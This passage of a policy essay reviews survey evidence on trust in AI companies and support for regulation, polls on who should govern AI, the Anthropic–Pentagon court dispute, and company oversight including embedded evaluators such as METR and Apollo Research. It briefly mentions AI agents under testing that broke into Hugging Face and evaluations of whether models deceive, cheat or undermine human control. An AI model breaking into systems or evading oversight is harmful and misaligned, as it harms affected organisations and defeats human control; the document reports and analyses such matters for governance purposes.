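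Bullock and colleagues then compared people with similar backgrounds, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government and in AI itself. When trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher (about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale), support for slowing AI was 0.27 standard deviations lower (about 0.4 points). The link with support for bans was weaker, at 0.11. When the researchers also accounted for how risky people thought AI was, the link with slowing fell by about half, to 0.14, and the link with bans disappeared.

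Their results on government fit Pitlik and Kouba's condition. On its own, trust in government was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI, partly because people who trust the government also tend to trust companies. But among people with the same trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more supported slowing AI more. Two of the three government questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the link was weaker but still positive.

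Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast found no statistically significant link between confidence in technology companies and support for AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. In their main model, which accounts for perceived risk and trust in government, people with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low confidence.

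That result is stronger evidence against the theory than "not significant" suggests. The theory predicts a negative relationship, with people who trust companies wanting less regulation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.29, which excludes almost all negative values.

A second model in the study's supplementary tables shows a significant link in the opposite direction. It predicts whether people agreed at all that AI requires regulation, instead of how strongly. People with high confidence in technology companies had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, which would raise agreement from 70% to about 75%. This is weak evidence, because it is one of many estimates and depends on where the researchers divided the scale. But neither model supports the idea that distrust of companies drives support for regulation in general.

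| | Bullock and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when | United States, May to July 2023 | Seven countries, December 2025 |
| Trust in | AI companies | Technology companies in general |
| Support for | Slowing AI or banning some advanced AI | Regulating AI |
| Link with trust in companies | Negative for slowing AI; negative for bans until they account for perceived risk | None in the main model, positive in the second |

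The studies' different control variables probably don't explain their conflicting results. Before any controls, trust in companies had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI in the American study and +0.04 with support for regulation in the seven-country study.

The choice of countries could explain some of the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg give one average for all seven, which could hide a negative link among Americans. Opinions may also have changed between 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, and the end of 2025. And "technology companies" may have made people think of Apple or Amazon, which they can trust without having an opinion of OpenAI.

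Careless answers may also have affected the result. The main analysis of the seven-country survey included the about 39% of people who failed a demanding attention check. Random answers usually push correlations towards zero, so they could have hidden a negative link but are less likely to have created a positive one.

The most plausible explanation is that slowing AI and regulating it are different things. Someone who trusts AI companies might still want privacy rules and safety tests but see no need to delay the next model.

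### Evidence from heavy users and the two parties

Anthropic's survey lets us check this explanation because it covered both subjects in the same country at the same time. The heaviest users, who trusted AI companies more than the public did, were also much less likely to say AI development should slow down or stop. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public, and their preferences in the eight areas of regulation were nearly the same as everyone else's.

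These heavy users therefore resemble the trusting people in both studies. They were less keen to slow AI, like those in the American study, and no less keen on regulation, like those in the seven-country study. But they also trusted government more. If trust in companies lowers support for government involvement and trust in government raises it, the two effects could have cancelled out. Their age and education could also matter more than trust.

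Differences between the parties also suggest that distrust goes with support for regulation, though less clearly. Democrats have less confidence in AI companies than Republicans do. In the poll that Labow describes, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and the AI Policy Institute found negligible partisan differences in its survey.

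In Anthropic's survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans supported government involvement in AI. The parties also disagree about regulation in general and about the president, so we can't attribute this gap to trust in AI companies.

### What people choose when they compare proposals

It is easy to agree that AI requires regulation, because respondents aren't told what the rules would be for or who would write them. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

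Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Because these three features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

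A proposal's purpose had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. These figures understate the preference for safety because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people chose safety about 61% of the time.

People preferred government to technology firms by only 3 points. When one proposal came from each, they chose the government's between 52% and 53% of the time. They had no clear preference between the two for workplace rules, but favoured government by about 5 points for policing and 3 points for warfare. Overall, they also preferred international to national rules by about 3 points.

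Two other results suggest that most people don't feel strongly about who writes the rules. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, and the effect of position was about four times as large as the effect of whether a government or a company had written the proposal. A test for order effects also implies that the preference for government was close to zero in the first set of proposals people saw and emerged only in later sets. The random design keeps position from biasing the estimates, but people with strong views would probably have shown them from the start.

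The results also varied widely between countries. The table gives each preference in percentage points, and a negative number means that people preferred the alternative.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
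| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

*Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Pitlik and Kouba's condition may help explain the column on government and firms. People in most of these countries had more confidence in technology companies than in their own government. The difference was especially large in India and South Africa, where people showed no clear preference for government rules. Seven countries are too few to test the idea properly, and they differ in many other ways. For example, Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rules because their states are less equipped to govern complex technology.

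Individual answers provide some further support. People with high confidence in technology companies preferred government rules less strongly than people with low confidence did, but they still slightly preferred them. People who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly. Trust therefore seems to have some influence on whom people want to write the rules, though it has little to do with whether they want rules at all.

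Most American voters did not trust technology executives to police themselves in 2023, yet Americans in this experiment preferred government rules by only 3 points. That small gap doesn't mean they trust companies to do so. The gap was likely small partly because participants had to compare companies with a government they also distrust. Another likely reason is that the experiment described both options as "regulation", which may have made the companies' version sound stricter than self-regulation usually is.

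### Distrust or fear?

In both studies, fear of AI predicts support for regulation better than distrust of companies does. When Bullock and colleagues included both in the same model, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. The same increase in trust in companies was associated with 0.14 standard deviations less support for slowing AI and essentially no change in support for bans. Adding perceived risk also raised the share of variation in support that the model explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI, and from 20% to 46% for bans.

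Similar wording probably exaggerates this advantage. Respondents used the same agreement scale to rate whether AI may harm future generations and whether they supported a ban. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would score high on both. The questions about trust in companies used other formats, so this tendency would do less to strengthen their link with support.

Perceived risk was less dominant in the seven-country survey. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. That difference was almost five times the difference for trust in technology companies, but about the same as the difference between people with high and low incomes. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation slightly less than those who saw it as an opportunity, so support didn't rise steadily with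 perceived risk.

Distrust and fear are also hard to compare because each may cause the other. For example, a woman might read that OpenAI failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised, lose trust in the company, conclude that its next model will be more dangerous, and want the government to slow it down. Her distrust would have caused her fear, so a study that compares her only with equally fearful people would miss most of the effect of distrust on her support for regulation.

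A man who reads about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face might become frightened of AI, and his fear might lead him both to want development slowed and to distrust the people building it. His distrust would not have affected his views about policy, but a study that did not account for his fear would make it look as if it had.

The better estimate of how much trust in companies affects support for slowing AI is 0.27 if most people are like the woman, and 0.14 if most are like the man. Even 0.14 could be too high, because something else could cause both the distrust and the support for restrictions. For example, a person who dislikes big business might distrust OpenAI and favour restrictions on it without having thought about AI at all. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these people.

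Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of AI increases support for regulating it. According to Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation, though only among people who knew more about technology. To test whether distrust has a similar effect, researchers could tell a random half of respondents about a safety promise an AI company had broken, then ask everyone about the same bill. They could also attribute the same warning about AI to a chief executive for some respondents and to a university scientist for others, and see whether the speaker's apparent motive changes support for the bill.

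People's views of existing law also matter. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The survey didn't measure trust in companies, and thinking the planned rules are too weak is almost the same as wanting stricter ones. Still, someone who deeply distrusts AI companies may not want another law if she believes existing laws already restrain them.

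Fear and distrust also seem to affect different preferences. In the conjoint experiment, people who saw AI as risky cared more about safety relative to innovation, but they differed less from other people on who should write the rules. Trust in companies was related to who people wanted to write the rules. If AI companies became more trustworthy and the public noticed, Americans might be more willing to let them help write the rules and less eager to slow them down. But most would probably still want safety rules as long as they thought the technology was dangerous.

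## If not the companies, who should govern powerful AI?

The government is the obvious alternative to the companies, but in Pew's February survey even more Americans lacked confidence in the government (67%) than in the companies. Anyone who wants to take decisions away from AI companies therefore has to explain who would make them instead and why people should accept the result.

### Little faith in either party

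Few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, according to the AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In an NBC News poll from March, reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans were better on AI, 19% thought Democrats were, 33% thought neither was good on it, and 24% thought they were about the same. Each party scored lower on AI than on any other issue in the poll, probably in part because few voters could describe either party's AI policy.

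Trust also seems to depend on who is in office. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025. Yet 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate it. The gap might well reverse under a Democratic president. If so, about half the country will be suspicious of any regulator that answers to the president from the start.

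In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found that 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. TechRound reports that 84% also feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. People may want an independent regulator because they don't expect ministers to stand up to the companies. But the 89% figure probably overstates how strongly people feel, because it is easy to support a regulator when nobody mentions what it would cost.

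Although confidence in the government is low, more Americans would give it the final say on AI safety than would give it to the companies. In June, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). 49% chose the government, 16% the companies, and 35% weren't sure. When Verasight asked about a particular case, whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to determine if a model was safe, 30% trusted the government more, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% didn't know enough about the situation to answer.

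### What people choose from a longer list

The government's lead over the companies disappears when pollsters offer more choices. In August 2026, Just Capital asked 1,000 American adults who should be responsible for monitoring AI development and safety (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Fewer than a quarter chose the most popular answer, an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale.

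| Who should monitor AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| A federal agency similar to the FDA | 23% |
| An industry coalition of AI technology leaders | 18% |
| An international board of industry experts | 13% |
| An association of industry leaders overseen by Congress | 11% |
| A bipartisan congressional committee | At most about 15% |
| Not sure | 20% |

The three options with "industry" in their names add up to 42%, more than the agency and the congressional committee together. Among people who use AI every day, 29% chose the industry coalition. Of these daily users, 78% also supported a pause, compared with 72% of all adults, so they weren't asking for faster development. Perhaps they think the people who build AI understand it best and should be the ones to check it.

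A December 2025 Fox News poll let voters choose between the technology industry and several parts of government. The industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). It came first only because the 61% who chose government were split among its parts. In a Future of Life Institute survey that included scientific organisations, people ranked the international ones first for deciding how the most advanced AI should develop, and technology companies fourth.

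No institution is a clear favourite in these polls. People's answers depend heavily on which options a poll offers, and a fifth of Just Capital's respondents had no answer. Politicians therefore have a lot of freedom to choose how AI is governed, but they can't assume that voters will defend that choice when a company or a president attacks it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over military use of Claude brought the question of whether a company or a government should decide how AI is used to court. Anthropic was already selling Claude to the military without its usual bans on work such as designing weapons or destroying critical infrastructure, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. It kept two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

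In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed. On February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department then ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. The government usually applies that label to companies from countries it considers adversaries. Yet Goldman's *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military was using a system containing Claude to help choose targets in Iran.

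Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's views. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling also stopped Trump from banning Anthropic across the whole government and Hegseth from forbidding military contractors to deal with the company at all, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

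On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that under a broader 2018 law, a supplier is a risk if it might manipulate its product so that it fails, even without meaning harm. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor openly enforcing limits that the government dislikes.

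On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on November 20, the request was undecided and the September ruling was still in force.

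### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's side has a strong democratic argument, because voters can punish a president for a badly fought war but have no say over who sits on Anthropic's board. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) argues that no company should dictate the terms of war, especially a rich one with its own ideology. Private control of a military tool can have serious consequences. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service around Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine's elected leaders couldn't overrule his decision, which some people admired as cautious and others found appalling.

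AI also gives a supplier more lasting influence than most weapons do. A company that sells artillery shells can't change them after delivery, whereas Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The appeals court answered that the military can't keep using old models forever, and worried that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. The department also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding.

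Amodei accepted much of the principle. In a February letter quoted in QOSHE's *The Pentagon at War with Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values. His critics can fairly question his right to identify those cases.

The supplier's defenders can answer that refusing to help with something is different from deciding whether it happens. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its products to stop American prisons using them in lethal injections. State legislatures still decided whether to execute people, and some states found other drugs or methods. Similarly, the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, which agreed to a deal within days. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg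 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

This defence holds only if there are other suppliers. If only one company had a model good enough to defend the country, its refusal would amount to a veto over military policy. In early 2026, several companies had such models.

The "any lawful use" standard is also less democratic than it sounds. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn such purchases into detailed records of millions of people's lives without Congress voting for it. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is a departmental policy, which the defense secretary can rewrite. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* argues that Anthropic was setting limits that legislators should have set. That is a good criticism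 of Congress but a weak reason to rely on Anthropic, which has dropped other restrictions when they became expensive.

A government may decline to buy a product with conditions it dislikes, and a company may decline to sell without them. Punishing a company for refusing is much harder to justify. The government's right to choose its suppliers justifies removing Claude from military systems, but not forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic even on civilian work. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The technology trade association CCIA similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could make them a "risk". If companies conclude from this case that refusing puts too much of their business at risk, the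 government will lose a source of honest objections.

### Elected governments and independent agencies

Six kinds of body could plausibly govern powerful AI. The table rates each on legitimacy (whether the people affected accept its right to decide), competence, independence from companies and politicians, and speed. The ratings are rough judgements, and good design could raise any of them.

| Body | Legitimacy | Competence | Independence | Speed |
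|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | High | Low to medium | Low, since it also buys and uses AI | Slow by statute, fast by executive order |
| Independent agency | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Medium, once it exists |
| Industry-funded standards body | Low | High | Low | Fast |
| Public ownership | Medium to high | Low so far | High from companies, low from politicians | Slow |
| International body | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Slow |
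| Citizens' assembly | High on questions of values | Low without expert help | High | Slow |

Elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much danger a country should accept in exchange for faster medical research, because that is a question of values. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want legislators to act quickly and to give civil society and the people AI affects a voice in the rules.

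Without such a law, officials have improvised. Axios reports that the Trump administration publicly resisted anything like an FDA for AI, yet was behind that summer's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Officials acted much faster than Congress could have, but improvised decisions give companies no clear standard to meet. They also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government is treating its friends and critics alike, which matters here because one of the companies is suing the government.

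An independent agency could apply published rules with a permanent expert staff. Amodei wants one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power from its first day to block a model's release. The comparison is attractive because flying is extremely safe, but the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators delegate such work partly because the manufacturer employs more people who understand the product. An AI agency would have the same problem, and frontier companies can pay researchers far more than any government does.

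Politicians can weaken an agency too. The American government already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kahn (*A FINRA for AI?*, 2026) reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, while officials were fighting over who should lead on AI policy. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier company, so an agency that refuses to hire them because it would invite suspicion will struggle to do its job.

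### A standards body that the companies pay for

Demis Hassabis proposes solving the shortage of expertise with a standards body funded by the companies and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to Kahn, Hassabis's July 14 proposal would put independent technical experts and people from the open-source community on the body's board. The body would define which models count as frontier models, test them for safety and security, and work with government laboratories on national security.

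At first, companies would voluntarily submit models at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States. The staged approach helped win over people who dislike regulation. David Sacks, who dismissed Amodei's later proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also oversees FINRA.

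Google, Hassabis's employer, had proposed much the same thing three weeks earlier. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) made the company's case for a federally overseen, industry-backed organisation that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. Hassabis's proposal may still be good, but we can't treat it as one scientist's disinterested view.

FINRA's own record raises doubts. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits thought at least 13 qualified. Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wants independent audits of whether companies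 meet the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

Industry bodies work better when every company suffers for one company's mistake. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. A government regulator that could close plants backed the institute. If one AI company's model caused a disaster, its rivals would also suffer somewhat, but they might gain its customers. The body Hassabis proposes would therefore need strong government backing from the start, but his plan leaves that until later.

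### Public ownership

A publicly owned developer would have no shareholders pushing it to release a model early. Switzerland has tried this on a small scale. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model, and documented how they trained it. Researchers can study it without a company's permission. But Apertus is far less capable than the best commercial models, and to own a frontier model, a country would have to spend tens of billions of dollars or take over a company that already has one.

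Owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily give a government control of it. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Taxpayers can gain if the shares rise, which would ease the worry that AI will enrich only its owners, but the public gets little say in what the company does.

Full government ownership has the opposite problem. If the government had owned Claude in February 2026, Hegseth wouldn't have needed anyone's agreement to use it for mass surveillance. The same officials would have built the model, used it and judged whether it was safe. For anyone who fears that a leader might use AI to escape democratic checks, this is probably the most dangerous of the six options, unless the legislature and the courts control the owner tightly.

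### International bodies

National rules can't stop a dangerous model built abroad. Axios reports that Sam Altman, writing in the Financial Times, proposed an American-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and its members would use access to frontier models and markets to pressure others to comply.

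That leverage is weakest against the countries that matter most, because a country with good models of its own loses less by staying out of an American club. China already has Kimi K3 and is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Nuclear inspection also failed to stop a determined North Korea, which left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. AI would be harder to inspect, since it is more difficult to tell what a data centre is training than to count centrifuges.

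The United Nations took a more modest first step in August 2025, when its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel can assess evidence but has no power over any developer. It could at least give rival governments a shared account of the danger. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in most of the countries studied slightly preferred international rules to national ones.

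### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear from experts, discuss a question and recommend an answer. Its members don't have to win elections and usually have no shares to protect. Ireland used one in 2016 and 2017 to consider its ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for years. The 99 members recommended changing the law, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

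The British innovation charity Nesta ran smaller-scale workshops on Magic Notes, an AI tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' conversations. Afterwards, 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. TechRound contrasts this with the 13% who were satisfied with the existing social care process before the discussion, but the two figures come from different questions, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. The workshops do suggest that ordinary people can assess a particular AI tool once someone explains it. In a separate Nesta poll, 52% wanted public involvement before AI enters public services, and only 20% wanted to leave the decision to technical specialists.

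A citizens' assembly is a poor way to decide whether a model that finished training last week is safe to release. Assemblies are more useful for questions that will last for years, such as whether the police may use AI to follow people who are not suspected of a crime. They usually have only as much power as politicians give them. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly unfiltered, then weakened or dropped many of them.

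### Dividing the work

Several bodies could share the work of governing powerful AI. Suppose a company trains a model that might help someone design a virus. Congress could decide in advance, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly, how much such risk is acceptable. An industry-funded technical body could write and run the tests. A public agency that takes no industry money could then decide whether the company may release the model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Most Americans would probably accept the main parts of this arrangement, since 89% of Verasight's respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% supported federal power to block a risky one.

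The arrangement has a gap when the government is the customer. Kahn points out that rules on commercial release wouldn't cover a model that a country builds only for its military. An agency whose head the president can dismiss is also unlikely to stop the president's Secretary of War. Courts are more independent, but they are slow. Nearly seven months passed between Hegseth's designation and the September ruling, longer than a frontier model usually stays the best available.

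Congress could close much of the gap by passing its own limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Those limits might be stricter or looser than Anthropic's, but they would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and they would still apply if Anthropic changed its policy.

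## What could make a company's stated motives believable?

Until Congress sets such limits, frontier AI companies will have created or agreed to most of the checks on their own conduct. A check makes a company's stated motive more believable if it would expose or stop the company when its interest and its promise conflict, whatever its leaders intend. Shoppers don't need to know whether a butcher is honest if an inspector tests his scales without warning. The inspection is less reassuring if the butcher chose the inspector, limits what he can see and can dismiss him.

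It matters who appoints an AI company's overseers, what they can see, what they can block, and who can abolish the arrangement. Creating a strong check can also be evidence of good faith, but only if the company's leaders give up power they can't easily take back.

### Public benefit status

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's for-profit business. This status adds no overseers. The company's own directors decide how much weight to give the public purpose, and courts will accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake, and chose something a sensible person could approve. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to hire an outside auditor.

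Only shareholders can sue to make the directors do this weighing. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, about 20,600 shares would have been enough, so even a small fund could bring a case. Someone defrauded by a stranger using Claude couldn't sue under this law unless they owned enough shares.

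Shareholders can drop a company's public benefit corporation status by a simple majority vote unless its charter requires a larger majority. Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on most matters.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a stronger check. The company chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors in consultation with the company. The trustees can elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors without anyone else's consent.

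The trustees can't block a model's release themselves. If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that had failed a safety test, the trustees would first have to hear about it, and their three directors would then need a fourth vote to stop the release. Before Anthropic loosened its safety policy in May 2025, its rules required the board to consult the trustees on the policy but didn't give them a veto.

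Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together could still overrule the trust, founders who regretted giving the trustees power might be able to take it back.

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over its company, since it appoints and can remove every director. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set further conditions when she allowed the 2025 restructuring. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its information. OpenAI must also tell Jennings's office before it makes significant changes to its governance.

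The Foundation's oversight of OpenAI would be harder for the company's leaders to abolish than Anthropic's trust would be for Anthropic's leaders, because the Foundation is a charity and the attorneys general of two states can take it to court. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of them also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise. Formal power may not be enough either. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

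Outsiders also can't tell how the committee uses its authority. In November 2025, Kolter wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. The power to halt a release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

### METR inside Anthropic

Directors mostly see what executives show them, but an evaluator who works inside the company can look for herself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, but some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally.

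Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving the nonprofit evaluator METR access like an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can make METR redact some sensitive information but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), can't veto METR's reports.

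METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, and in November it published a finding that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more certain than the private one. The public version said AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

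Anthropic publicly described its speed-up as "less than two". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's private figures, but it understated how close the company thought it might be to doubling its speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

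A company near its own warning threshold has a reason to understate how close it is. But in September Amodei named the same acceleration as his first reason for slowing AI development, so Anthropic was hardly hiding it. METR's correction is useful whether the original wording was careless or deliberate. On November 10, five days after METR published the correction, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

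METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

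Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good safety reason, but a company protecting trade secrets would redact the same pages. METR was free to say that redactions had affected its report and to describe in general terms what was missing, but readers who don't trust Anthropic still have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see.

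### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, covers agreements with four organisations, whose access is narrower than Altman promised. The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
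| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo can't freely publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
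| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees about the access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

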